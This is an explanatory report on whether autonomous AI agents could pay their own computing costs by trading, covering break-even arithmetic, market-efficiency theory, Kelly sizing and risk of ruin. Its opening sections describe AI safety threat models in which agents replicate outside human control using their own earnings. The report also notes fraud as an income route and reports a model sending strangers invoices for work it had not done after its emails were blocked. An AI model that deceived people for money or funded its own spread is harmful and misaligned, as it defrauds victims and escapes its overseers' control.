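# Whether autonomous AI agents could profit from financial and crypto trading

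## What trading would have to earn to keep an AI agent running

A trading agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, decides what to buy and sell, and ordinary software carries out the orders. Most such agents work for an owner, who pays for the model and keeps any profit. A self-funding agent must pay for its own computing and hosting out of what it earns, and it stops when the money runs out. Trading is an obvious way to earn this money. Whether it could cover the bills depends on how much money the agent has to trade with, its rate of return, and how much it costs to run. People often get this wrong by looking only at the rate of return.

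### Where the question comes from

The question comes from AI safety research, where it began as one step in a worst-case scenario. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, set out to measure "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has this ability to the extent that it can make money, turn money into more computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change course when a strategy fails, all without help. Such a system might spread in many copies outside human control and pay for the spread with its own earnings. The paper gave freelance work and cybercrime as examples of income but did not list trading. The four agents it tested, which ran on GPT-4 and an early Claude, completed only the easiest of twelve tasks. That result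 is three years old and is weak evidence about current models.

The UK government's AI Security Institute later built RepliBench, a benchmark that tests the separate skills an AI would need to replicate itself, such as passing the identity checks of financial services and buying computing from a cloud provider. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 of these tests, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at the early steps, obtaining money and computing, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. The institute warns that the tests are simplified and that success in them may not carry over to real conditions. Passing an identity check also doesn't show that a model can make a profit, so the scores don't establish which line of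 business would support a replicating system.

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use income to separate two levels of independence for AI agents. A sponsor pays for the agent until it controls its own funds and its expected revenue covers its operating costs. Even then, anyone who can shut down its server can stop it. The agent can copy itself faster than others can take the copies down, and rewrite its own strategies, only at higher levels. Qu and colleagues consider trading in shares and cryptocurrencies as one source of income, but concede that there is little evidence so far of agents supporting themselves for long.

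People have still tried to build agents that earn their own money. Truth Terminal is a chatbot with a social-media account and a crypto wallet, and on Spore.fun, agents with wallets compete and reproduce. Qu and colleagues note that most such projects rely on one source of money, usually issuing a "meme coin", a token whose price depends only on attention. Selling a newly created token is more like issuing shares than trading, so a fortune made that way is weak evidence that trading is profitable.

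Conway's Automaton is a free template for self-funding agents. According to *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, from the crypto news outlet Bankless, the software checks the agent's wallet at intervals, cuts back activity when the balance runs low and stops at zero. The agent buys servers and model calls with stablecoins, tokens whose issuers aim to keep them worth one dollar, and needs no account or identity check to do so. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected that agents of this kind "lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI". His objection concerns oversight rather than whether the agents can earn enough to keep running. Bankless adds that the computing marketplace is still unproven at any scale.

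Trading looks attractive partly because AI agents have done badly at earning money in other ways. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google devised and ran 15 small businesses. All 15 lost money, between $18 and $503 each, and they made 12 sales in total. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business started with $1,000 and a US bank account, and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best average result, a loss of $89, having sold nothing and spent little. Few human businesses would show a profit after 77 hours either, so the test is better evidence of how slowly customers arrive than of what the models could do in a year. But a trader does not have to wait for customers. Crypto markets are open day and night, anyone with a funded wallet can trade in them, and the proceeds go into the same wallet that pays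 for the servers.

Crypto is the usual venue for an agent without a legal identity because whoever holds a wallet's cryptographic key controls the money in it, whereas a bank or broker requires a verified person or company behind an account. A wallet lets an agent pay and trade without a human approving each step, but this gives it less freedom than some promoters suggest. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes such automation from autonomy because the operators of the model and the servers can still switch the agent off.

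### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues write the condition for a self-funding agent as an inequality between expected revenue and operating cost over some period, say a month:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}$$

The left side is expected revenue. The operating cost on the right adds up what the agent pays to run the model (inference), for outside tools, for servers and storage, in transaction fees, and for failed attempts that it has to repeat. For an agent that lives by trading, revenue is its bankroll, the capital it has to trade with, multiplied by its rate of return. With W for the bankroll, r for the net return and C for the cost of computing and hosting over the same period, the condition becomes

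$$W \times r \geq C, \qquad r = g - f - i - p - t$$

where g is the gross return on the agent's positions, f the fees and spreads it pays, i its price impact, p its funding payments (negative if it receives them) and t its expected loss to theft. Since trading fees are already inside r, C must not count them a second time.

Suppose an agent costs $1,000 a year to run. It needs $20,000 in capital to cover that at a net annual return of 5%, or $5,000 at 20%. If it earns less than its costs, it can keep running for a while by spending its capital, but this lowers its income and widens the shortfall each year. Even an agent whose average return covers its costs can go broke in a bad month.

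C also rises as the agent trades more, because each look at the market is a model call that someone has to pay for. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven models that were each given $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing and used about $2,800 of inference, more than the $2,100 they had started with between them. If an agent's owner pays for the model separately, the trading account's balance leaves out that bill, so the account can grow while the agent as a whole runs at a loss.

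### What comes off the gross return

The deductions in r are easy to underrate, because each looks small on a single trade.

The highest bid for a share might be $99.90 while the lowest asking price is $100.10. This gap is the bid-ask spread. An agent that buys a share and immediately sells it loses 20 cents, or 20 basis points (hundredths of a percent). If it did this with its whole bankroll once a day, it would lose about half its money in a year from the spread alone.

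Leverage means borrowing to hold a position larger than one's own capital. With $1,000 of its own, an agent might borrow $9,000 and hold $10,000 of bitcoin. A 5% rise would then earn it $500, or half its capital. A 10% fall would wipe out the full $1,000, but the exchange would close the position somewhat earlier to protect the loan. Traders call this forced closure liquidation. Without leverage, an agent with $1,000 in bitcoin would still have $900 after the same fall and could wait for a recovery.

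Crypto traders mostly take leverage through perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of an asset and never expire. Regular funding payments between the two sides keep the contract close to the asset's price. When the contract trades above that price, traders who have bet on a rise pay those who have bet on a fall, and when it trades below, the payments are reversed. At a rate of 0.01% every eight hours, the payment on the $10,000 position is $1 each time, or nearly $1,100 over a year, which is more than the $1,000 the agent put up.

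A decentralised exchange is a program on a blockchain through which people trade without a firm in the middle. Many are automated market makers, which hold a pool of two assets and set the price by a formula, often one that keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose a pool holds 10 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and $30,000 in stablecoins, giving a quoted price of $3,000 and a product of 300,000. An agent that buys one ether leaves nine in the pool. To keep the product at 300,000, the pool must then hold $33,333, so the agent pays $3,333. The extra 11% over the quoted price is called price impact. In a pool a hundred times larger, the same purchase would cost about $3,003.

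The agent's trading income also has to cover expected losses from theft, since no bank will reverse a transfer out of its wallet. A 3% chance each year of losing everything lowers the expected annual return by about three percentage points.

### Four places the money can come from

Some trading income is payment for bearing market risk. An agent that buys and holds a broad share fund accepts that the price may fall. Over long periods, investors who took this risk have earned more than they would have by holding cash. This part of a return is called beta. Earning it takes no skill and almost no computing, and the amount grows in proportion to the bankroll.

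Alpha is the part of a return that market and style exposure don't explain, and it is the usual measure of skill. If the market rises 12% in a year and an agent with the same exposure makes 15%, the extra three points could be alpha or luck. An agent might earn alpha by reading a company's results and buying before other traders adjust the price.

Traders can also earn fees by providing liquidity, which lets others trade immediately. Someone who deposits both assets in an exchange's pool collects a small fee on every trade made through it. The main danger is adverse selection, meaning that the people most eager to trade may be those who know the quoted price is out of date.

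The last source is deception. An agent could buy an obscure token, spread a false rumour about it and sell to people who believed it. The threat models do not exclude this, and from the start Kinniment and colleagues counted cybercrime among the ways to make money. The agent's owner need not be malicious. Qwen 3.8, one of the seven models in the Bottleneck Labs experiment, sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it had not done, after email providers had blocked its messages. It collected nothing, and the company voided the invoices. Qu and colleagues expect the pressure towards such behaviour to grow over time, since an agent that adapts to whatever earns most may drift into illegal business if that earns more.

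In a simple calculation of alpha, any return that the market does not explain counts as skill, even if it came from liquidity fees or fraud. A high alpha is therefore a reason to check where the money came from.

### Beating the market and paying the bills

A self-funding agent with enough capital can cover its costs from beta, the return from exposure to the overall market. Evidence that an agent does not beat the market is therefore not evidence that it cannot cover its costs, or vice versa.

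An agent's trading profit depends on its capital and the market's return as well as its skill, so beating the market doesn't guarantee that it can cover its running costs. If those costs are $2,000 a year and the market returns 7%, an agent with $50,000 that earns 5% has trailed the market, but its $2,500 profit covers its costs. An agent with $500 that earns 27% in the same year has a return most fund managers would envy, but it makes only $135 and runs out of money within months. In a year when the market falls 20%, an agent that loses 12% has beaten the market but has no profit to cover its costs.

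If an agent relies on beta to cover its costs, the hard part is getting the capital. An owner could supply it, but that owner could buy the same fund directly and save the cost of the agent. Otherwise the agent must earn the money or steal it. Beta is also little help to an agent that is meant to make copies of itself. If n copies share one bankroll, the condition becomes W × r ≥ nC, so the agent with $50,000 can support itself but not a second copy. Copies that rely on alpha need less capital each, but they compete for the same trades if they all follow the same strategy.

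The main question is whether an agent with little capital could keep earning far more than the market pays for bearing risk. Several kinds of evidence address different parts of this question. Economic theory predicts how much profit other traders should leave for a newcomer, and under which conditions. Risk-of-ruin calculations give the capital an agent would need and the odds that bad luck would bankrupt it before it could succeed. Records of fund managers and individual traders cover decades and many thousands of people, so they are the best guide to how rare lasting skill is, though a program's costs and weaknesses differ from a person's. Measurements of high-frequency firms and blockchain bots show who would be on the other side of the agent's trades. Yields from lending and providing liquidity show what capital can earn with little forecasting.

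Backtests, which simulate an agent's trades on past data, can cover years of trading and be repeated many times, but the model's training data may have included what prices did next. Contests at live prices avoid that problem, but most are too short to tell skill from luck. Records of scam and manipulation cases can show how much agents lose to deceivers and how much deceivers make, at least where someone was caught. Only the financial accounts of agents that trade real money and pay their own bills show whether an agent earns enough to keep running once theft and inference costs are counted, and the owners choose which of those results to publish.

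## Theory of why market prices leave little profit for a newcomer

An agent with little capital needs a return far above what the market pays for bearing risk, and the excess has to come from other traders. For more than fifty years, economists have studied when traders leave such profits for others. They were thinking of people and firms, but their arguments depend on what a trader knows and what trading costs, so they apply equally to a program.

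### Efficient markets

Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices "fully reflect" the available information. When a company announces that its profits have doubled, traders in such a market bid up the share at once, and anyone who buys afterwards earns only the normal return for the share's risk. Fama described this as a "fair game". If r is a share's return over the next period, r̄ the return investors require for its risk, and Φ the information already in the price, then

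$$\mathbb{E}[\,r - \bar{r} \mid \Phi\,] = 0$$

If prices fully reflect the information in Φ, a trading rule that uses only that information has an expected gain of zero over the required return. An agent in such a market can still earn the return for bearing market risk (beta), but it cannot expect to earn anything beyond the required return (alpha).

The hypothesis has three forms, which differ in what information Φ contains. In the weak form, Φ contains past prices, so an agent gains nothing by searching charts for patterns. In the semi-strong form, it contains all public information, such as company reports and news, which includes nearly everything a language model can read. In the strong form, it also contains private information, so even a director who knows of a secret merger has no advantage. Fama found no important evidence against the first two forms and limited evidence against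 the strong form, though he did not expect such an extreme hypothesis to be literally true.

An agent that reads only public prices and news can therefore expect to beat the market only if the semi-strong form fails somewhere. Fama wrote that disagreement about the news does not make a market inefficient unless some investors can consistently make better evaluations of it than those already reflected in market prices. People who build trading agents are assuming that a language model can make such evaluations.

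Early tests of "filter" rules show how small a market inefficiency can be. Under such a rule, a trader buys a share after it has risen by a set percentage from a low, then sells it and bets on a fall after it has dropped by the same percentage from a high. Fama and Marshall Blume found that filters of 0.5% to 1.5% beat holding the share, because very short price movements tended to continue. But the rule required so many trades that costs of about 0.1% per purchase and sale, the minimum for a member of the New York Stock Exchange, wiped out the advantage.

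In *Efficient Capital Markets: II*, Fama (1991) called the extreme version of the hypothesis "surely false" because information and trading always cost something. He preferred a weaker version, in which prices reflect information up to the point where acting on it costs as much as it earns. On this view, a market can be efficient for a trader with high costs and still leave a profit for one with low costs.

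Fama also pointed out that any test of market efficiency has to assume what a normal return would be. What looks like alpha could be the usual reward for a risk that the comparison left out. This is a serious problem for claims about agents that hold small, volatile tokens.

### Sharpe's arithmetic

A second argument does not depend on what each investor knows. *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (Sharpe, 1991) divides investors into passive ones, who hold every share in proportion to its market value, and active ones, who hold any other mix.

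Suppose the shares in a market are worth $100 billion and passive investors own $40 billion of them. The market returns 8%, or $8 billion. Passive investors receive $3.2 billion, which is 8% of their holdings. The other $4.8 billion goes to active investors, who own the remaining $60 billion, so they also earn 8%. If active investors spend 1% a year on research and trading and passive investors spend 0.1%, the active group earns 7% after costs and the passive group earns 7.9%.

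This doesn't prevent any particular trader from winning. Sharpe noted that some active managers can beat passive ones after costs if they manage a minority of the active money. A single agent with $10,000 could easily be in that minority. A large population of agents that run on the same few models and make the same trades might not be, because as it grew there would be fewer other traders for it to beat.

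Average returns are lower in the perpetual futures that many crypto traders use. Shareholders as a group earn a return, whereas one side's gain in a futures contract is the other side's loss. Traders in these contracts, as a group, therefore break even before fees and lose money after them.

*Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* (Pedersen, 2018) disputed Sharpe's first step. Passive investors have to trade too, because companies issue and buy back shares and index providers change the lists that passive funds follow. Active traders can profit by taking the other side of these trades, a source of income Sharpe left out, and may be worth positive fees even as a group. But a newcomer must compete for that income with everyone else who can see that an index fund is about to buy.

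### Why some profit has to remain

If prices already reflected all information, nobody would pay to gather it, and prices could not come to reflect it. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models this paradox. In the model, a risky asset pays u = θ + ε. Any trader can pay c to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε. Traders who don't pay can infer something about θ from the price, which rises when informed traders buy. But random changes in the asset's supply also move the price, so these traders can estimate θ only roughly.

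Traders go on buying information until those who pay for it are no better off than those who don't. When some traders pay and others don't, the condition can be rearranged as

$$c = \frac{1}{2a}\,\ln\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u \mid P)}{\mathrm{Var}(u \mid \theta)}$$

where a measures how much traders dislike risk. The top of the fraction is the uncertainty left to someone who sees only the price P, and the bottom is the uncertainty left to someone who has paid for θ. If information is expensive, the price must leave a lot unexplained, or nobody would buy it.

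The profit that remains in this model only compensates informed traders for their costs. Every trader faces the same cost c, but a newcomer that could learn θ for less would keep the difference. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models that read the news, which it says create value for a trader only if they turn text into useful probabilities more cheaply than competing investors can.

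But language models lower the cost of reading for everyone. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, as the cost of information falls, more traders become informed and the price reveals more of what they know. Below a certain cost, everyone is informed, all traders hold the same beliefs, and they stop trading. Real markets would not close, because people also trade to raise cash or reduce risk, but the profit from reading what everyone else has read would disappear.

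*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) modelled this more directly. One example compares an investor who visits a supplier and learns that orders are strong with one whose AI finds a subtle pattern in published reports. Only the first adds a new fact, and an agent limited to public text is always like the second. As more investors run such analyses, their trades move the price to reflect the results, so others can infer them from the price without doing the analysis. As adoption spread, the benefit of upgrading to a more capable AI fell by more than half in Shimao's main example and by 44% in simulated markets where neural networks did the trading. Before computing costs, the benefit stayed above zero in both.

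There are signs of the same process in real prices. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) simulated trading on ChatGPT's reading of headlines. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, its average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of its returns, fell from 6.54 in late 2021 to 1.22 in early 2024. They call this suggestive evidence, since much else changed in those years. However, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) cites a finding that hedge funds that adopt generative AI earn abnormal returns 2 to 4% a year higher than funds that don't. Early adopters may be profiting while others catch up, or better funds may adopt new tools sooner.

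### Trading against someone who knows more

A newcomer can also lose money. In *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, Glosten and Milgrom (1985) showed that a dealer with no expenses or profit would still charge a bid-ask spread, because some customers know more than the dealer.

Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $110 or $90, with equal odds. One customer in five knows which. The other four buy or sell at random, for reasons of their own. If the true value is $110, all the informed customers buy and so do half of the rest, so 60% of customers are buyers. If it is $90, only 40% are. A purchase therefore raises the chance that the share is worth $110 from 50% to 60%, and the dealer has to ask

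$$0.6 \times \$110 + 0.4 \times \$90 = \$102$$

By the same reasoning, the dealer offers to buy at $98. An uninformed buyer who pays $102 loses $2, because the share is worth $100 on average, while an informed buyer pays the same price for a share worth $110 and gains $8. Out of every 100 customers, 80 lose $2 each and 20 gain $8 each, so the dealer passes $160 from the uninformed to the informed and makes no profit.

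Suppose an agent joins this market with a model that predicts the share's value correctly 55% of the time. When it predicts a rise, the share is worth 0.55 × $110 + 0.45 × $90 = $101 on average, but the agent pays $102. It therefore loses an average of $1 per trade, even though most of its predictions are right. To break even, it would have to be right 60% of the time. If half of all customers were informed, the dealer would ask $105, and the agent would need to be right 75% of the time.

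Glosten and Milgrom note that their informed traders may simply be people who are especially skilled at processing public information. An agent that understands an announcement perfectly, but a minute after its competitors, therefore loses to them. Its builder may not notice, since each loss looks like an ordinary trade at the quoted price. In extreme cases, so many traders are informed that the dealer cannot find any prices that avoid a loss, and trading stops.

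*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a single insider who trades over a series of auctions. The insider spreads purchases over time among other people's random orders, and dealers adjust the price based on the total of all orders. The insider's profit comes from the losses of the people who place the random orders.

### How quickly known patterns lose their value

If traders compete away the profit from any pattern they learn about, a pattern in share prices should weaken once someone publishes it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, checked 97 published predictors of share returns, such as a company's size or its recent price gains. For each predictor, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and selling short (betting on a fall in) the fifth with the lowest.

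The predictors' average return was 0.58% a month over the period the original researchers studied, 0.40% between the end of that period and publication, and 0.26% after publication. After adjusting for differences between predictors, McLean and Pontiff estimate that returns were 26% below their original level before publication and 58% below it afterwards. At most, the first 26% came from chance patterns in old data. They attribute the further 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it. If the returns had been a fair reward for risk, publication should have made no difference.

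Those figures leave out trading costs. *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies* (Chen and Velikov, 2023) subtracts them from the returns of 204 predictors. The average return fell from 0.68% a month to 0.44% after costs, to 0.09% after publication, and to 0.04% in the years after 2005, when electronic trading had become cheap and fast. The paper's best combinations of predictors earned about 0.2% a month. These figures still omit price impact and the fees for selling short, which would probably eliminate the rest of the average predictor's return.

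An agent that costs $1,000 a year to run would need about $208,000 in capital to break even at a return of 0.04% a month, or about $42,000 at 0.2%. These returns come from prediction alone, and the same capital in a share fund would probably earn more from exposure to the overall market (beta). A language model trained on the finance literature can use the published patterns from the start, but its competitors have had the same papers for years.

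### The best case for a small agent

A newcomer's best chance of profit is in trades too small to interest large funds. For example, a trader might be able to invest $20,000 in a mispriced token before its own orders correct the price, and earn 25% a year, or $5,000. A fund with $1 billion would not pay an analyst to find an extra $5,000. An agent that costs $1,000 a year to run would keep $4,000, and it could search thousands of obscure markets that no professional watches.

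Chen and Velikov found some support for this in microcaps, the smallest listed companies. One strategy they cite would have earned 2.1% a month after trading costs between 1991 and 2014 if it could trade in microcaps. At that rate, the agent would need only about $4,000. But the result is simulated, researchers designed the strategy carefully, and the period includes years before modern electronic trading.

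McLean and Pontiff likewise found that returns held up best in shares that are volatile and hard to trade. That difficulty helps explain why the profit remains, and the agent would face it too. Even if large funds ignore a $5,000 opportunity, other small agents can compete for it. If anyone can rent the same model for the same price, newcomers will keep arriving until the opportunity pays little more than the cost of finding it.

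Limits to arbitrage give the newcomer another chance to profit. Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, and it can fail if the price gap widens before it closes. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued that professional traders are vulnerable to this because they manage other people's money, and clients tend to withdraw it after losses, just when the opportunity is greatest. An agent that owns its capital has no clients to withdraw it, but it still has monthly bills to pay, and if it has borrowed, the exchange may liquidate its position before the gap closes.

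*Trading and Arbitrage in Cryptocurrency Markets* (Makarov and Schoar, 2020) found large and recurrent differences in the price of bitcoin between exchanges in 2017 and early 2018. The differences were much larger between countries than within them, which the paper linked to government controls on moving money abroad. To profit from such a difference, a trader has to sell bitcoin in the country where the price is higher and take the proceeds out, which usually requires a local bank account and a verified identity. An agent with only a wallet has neither, so it would have had the most trouble exploiting the largest differences. Prices from a boom in a young market are also weak evidence about what a trader would find in 2026.

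### What theory leaves to measurement

These arguments imply that no method can stay profitable if every trader can use it at the same cost, and that agents as a group cannot beat the market by trading mainly with each other. A single agent can still profit if it is cheaper to run or more accurate than its rivals, or if it looks for trades where they don't.

Theory cannot establish whether a real agent meets this condition. In the dealer example, the agent made a profit if it was right 65% of the time but lost money at 55%, and only trading records or careful tests can show which figure is closer for a given model in a given market. The models also cannot predict how long an edge would last before others copied it. An agent with an edge also has to survive long enough to use it, which depends on how much capital it starts with.

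## How much capital a trading agent needs and how likely it is to go broke

An agent with a real edge can still fail if its capital is too small for the profit to cover its bills, or if its positions are so large that an ordinary run of losses wipes out its capital. Both risks can be estimated with fairly simple arithmetic, starting from the cost of a single decision.

### The price of a decision

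In June 2026, DX Research Group, a lab that runs fleets of trading agents, replayed 416 trading situations from its records to several language models. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full set cost $8.25 with qwen3.7-plus, about 2 cents per decision, and $203.61 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, about 49 cents per decision, though the lab could not tell which of the two made better decisions.

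An agent that decides once an hour makes 8,760 decisions a year, which would cost about $174 with the cheap model or $4,290 with the expensive one. With a bankroll of $10,000, it would have to earn 1.7% a year to cover the cheap model or 43% to cover the expensive one, before paying for hosting or data.

The table below shows the capital an agent would need to break even at these prices. The returns are after trading costs but before the cost of running the model.

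| Model and schedule | Cost per year | Capital needed at 4% | Capital needed at 10% | Capital needed at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model, hourly | $174 | $4,350 | $1,740 | $580 |
| Cheap model, every five minutes | $2,085 | $52,100 | $20,800 | $6,950 |
| Expensive model, once a day | $179 | $4,480 | $1,790 | $600 |
| Expensive model, hourly | $4,290 | $107,000 | $42,900 | $14,300 |

An agent might earn about 4% by lending out its stablecoins, but it would hardly need a model making hourly decisions to do that. Using the expensive model once a day costs about the same as using the cheap one every hour, so the schedule matters as much as the choice of model.

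Simple decisions cost about as much in other experiments. The portfolio agent in *MemTrial* (2026) drafts each decision eight times with a small OpenAI model, and the eight drafts together cost about 5 cents on one benchmark and half a cent on another with shorter prompts. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a forecasting contest, puts the cost of web research and predictions on about seven questions at 2 to 30 cents, depending on the model. Much of the cost is for the text the model reads. In the options-trading benchmark *LiveOption* (2026), a single call had 4,600 to 20,300 input tokens (word fragments), depending on the task.

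Open-ended research costs far more. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had models build their own forecasting software and bet on a season of English football. One run with a model at the level of GPT-5.4 cost about $2,000, or roughly $17 for each of 120 matchdays. The agents started with a simulated bankroll of £220, so paying for the run themselves would have taken several times their capital.

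Prices for a given level of ability tend to fall. On a coding benchmark run by the software project Ruby on Rails (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 cost about half as much as Fable 5. If the same saving applied to trading, the expensive model's hourly decisions would cost about $2,100 a year.

An owner can also pay for a model to reason longer before it answers. Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, tested whether this improves trading returns. They had three inexpensive models score 100 US shares on each of 241 days in 2024, with different amounts of reasoning, and simulated a portfolio from the scores. None of nine comparisons between minimal and low reasoning established a worthwhile gain after trading costs, but the margins of error were too wide to rule one out. In a repeated test on a smaller set of days, extra reasoning lowered the return of DeepSeek's model by about 0.09% a day.

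The calls in that experiment cost between half a cent and two cents each, which is negligible for a large fund. Chen and Wang express inference spending in basis points of capital. By that measure, $100 of inference is 100 basis points of a $10,000 account and one basis point of a $1 million account.

### How large a position should be

Suppose an agent with $10,000 finds a bet that pays even money and wins 55% of the time. If it stakes 10% of its bankroll each time and wins 55 of 100 bets, it ends with about $16,500. If it stakes 30% instead, with the same wins and losses, it ends with about $2,000. The larger stakes lose money despite the agent's edge because an account that falls 30% needs a 43% gain to recover.

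In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out which stake makes a bankroll grow fastest in the long run. For a bet that wins with probability p and pays b dollars of profit per dollar staked, the share of the bankroll to stake is

$$f^* = \frac{bp - (1-p)}{b}$$

For the 55% bet, this gives 10%. *On Pareto theory of circulation of elites* (2014) states that betting above a certain stake shrinks the player's capital even when the game is favourable. For the 55% bet, that threshold is just under 20%.

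The same reasoning applies to a position in a share or a token. A gain of 10% followed by a loss of 10% leaves an account at 99% of where it started, and a gain and loss of 50% leave it at 75%. In general, a gain and a loss of size x cost x² over the two periods, or half of x² per period. Compound growth is therefore roughly the average return minus half the variance. If an agent puts a share f of its bankroll into an asset whose excess return (its return above the risk-free rate) has mean μ and variance σ², its account grows at about

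$$g(f) \approx f\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}f^2\sigma^2$$

above the risk-free rate. The first term rises in proportion to the position and the second with its square, so growth reaches a peak and then falls. Setting the slope, μ − fσ², to zero gives the Kelly position:

$$f^* = \frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

Suppose a token has an expected excess return of 8% a year and a volatility of 40%, or a variance of 0.16. The Kelly position is 0.08 / 0.16, or half the bankroll, and the account grows about 2% a year faster than cash. If the agent invests its whole bankroll, the account grows no faster than cash. With 2x leverage, it grows about 16% a year slower than cash, even though the position's expected return is 16% a year above cash. A few very lucky outcomes raise the expected return, but the typical account shrinks.

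Kelly's rule suits someone who cares only about long-run growth. The economist Robert Merton derived a more general rule that divides the position by a number for the investor's dislike of risk:

$$f = \frac{\mu}{\gamma\sigma^2}$$

When γ is 1, this is the Kelly position. An investor with a γ of 2 holds half as much, which traders call half Kelly.

### The chance of a deep loss

Even at the right size, a Kelly bettor has a rough time. Suppose an agent always bets a fraction k of the Kelly position. The logarithm of its bankroll then drifts upwards at a rate of (k − k²/2)μ²/σ², with a variance of k²μ²/σ². A random walk with an upward drift has a chance of exp(−2 × drift × distance / variance) of ever falling a given distance below its start. Substituting the two expressions gives the probability that the bankroll ever falls to a share x of its starting value:

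$$P = x^{\,2/k\,-\,1}$$

At full Kelly the exponent is 1, so the agent has a 50% chance of losing half its money at some point and a 10% chance of losing 90%. At half Kelly the exponent is 3, so the chance of halving drops to 12.5%, and the agent keeps 75% of the growth. At a quarter of Kelly, the chance of halving is below 1%, but the agent keeps only 44% of the growth. At twice Kelly the exponent is zero, so the account is certain to halve eventually.

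These formulas assume that returns are independent, with a constant mean and variance, and that the agent can adjust its position continuously at no cost. But token prices jump, and a leveraged position may be liquidated before the agent can reduce it. Hsieh and Barmish (2017), in *On Kelly Betting*, give examples of what goes wrong when investors rely on approximations like the one above, and treat drawdowns as a weakness of the theory that needs further work. *Optimal Betting* (2025) derives Kelly's rule from the law of large numbers, so the result applies to the long run, and an agent that has to pay bills soon may run out of money before then.

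The assumption most likely to fail is that the agent knows its edge. *KellyBench* includes a formula for what happens if it doesn't. Let q be the probabilities implied by the market's odds, p the agent's own estimates and p* the true probabilities. If the odds are fair and the agent bets according to its estimates, its bankroll grows at the rate

$$g = D(p^*\,\|\,q) - D(p^*\,\|\,p)$$

where D measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. The agent makes money only if its estimates are closer to the truth than the market's are. In the coin example, the market's odds imply 50% and the truth is 55%. An agent that believes 62% is right that the bet is favourable, but it stakes 24% of its bankroll each time and slowly goes broke.

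*The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) recommends staking only a fraction of Kelly for this reason, although this slows growth. The size of that fraction depends on how precisely the agent can measure its edge, which is difficult with a single volatile asset. If volatility is 40% a year, the average annual return over 25 years has a standard error of eight percentage points, as large as the edge in the token example. An agent that makes many small, unrelated bets would learn its edge faster.

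### Bills that do not shrink with the account

In theory, an agent that always bets a fixed fraction of its bankroll never loses all of it, because its bets shrink as the bankroll does. But it owes much of its server and tool costs regardless of how its trades perform, so it can still go broke.

A simple model shows the effect. Suppose the agent keeps its positions at a constant size in dollars. Its yearly profit after all running costs averages m, with a standard deviation of s, and it starts with a bankroll of W. If m is positive, the probability that it ever runs out of money is

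$$P(\text{ruin}) = \exp\left(-\frac{2mW}{s^2}\right)$$

If m is zero or negative, ruin is certain.

Suppose an agent with $10,000 makes an average of $2,000 a year before running costs, with a standard deviation of $3,000. Its Sharpe ratio is about 0.67 if cash earns no interest, which would be a respectable record for a professional. With running costs of $1,000, m is $1,000 and the chance of ruin is exp(−2.22), or about 11%. The next table shows the chance of ruin at other running costs, and with twice the capital behind the same positions.

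| Running costs per year | Chance of ruin with $10,000 | Chance of ruin with $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $174 | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| $1,000 | 11% | 1.2% |
| $1,500 | 33% | 11% |
| $1,800 | 64% | 41% |
| $2,000 or more | 100% | 100% |

The agent trades equally well in every row. When costs rise from $1,000 to $1,500, its chance of going broke triples, even though it still makes an average of $500 a year after costs. If it used the expensive model every hour, it would lose $2,290 a year, and $10,000 would last a little over four years on average.

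Extra capital greatly reduces the risk of ruin if m is positive, since doubling the bankroll squares the probability of ruin. If m is negative, extra capital only delays ruin. An agent could also take smaller positions after losses, but its expected profit would shrink too, while its hosting bill stayed the same. Making fewer model calls also saves money, if the agent can find the same trades while checking the market less often.

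This calculation, like Kelly's rule, assumes the edge is known. In the example with $1,000 of costs, if the agent's trading actually earns $1,000 a year instead of $2,000, m is zero and the risk of going broke rises from 11% to 100%.

### Copies that share a bankroll

An agent that copies itself multiplies its costs. If it splits its bankroll equally among n copies that all place the same bets, each copy has 1/n of the capital, the gross profit and the volatility, but pays the full running cost C. With G for the original agent's gross profit, the probability of ruin becomes

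$$P(\text{ruin}) = \exp\left(-\frac{2(G - nC)W}{s^2}\right)$$

This is the same as for a single agent with n times the costs. In the example with $1,000 of running costs, two copies would start with $5,000 each, earn $1,000 each and spend all $1,000 on running costs. Both would eventually go broke, and they would do so at the same time because they hold the same positions.

Copying can reduce an agent's risk of going broke if the copies are cheap, make unrelated bets and share their money. If each copy costs $250 a year, the chance of ruin is 2.0% for the original agent, 3.6% for two copies that place the same bets, and about 0.1% for two copies that place unrelated bets and share a fund.

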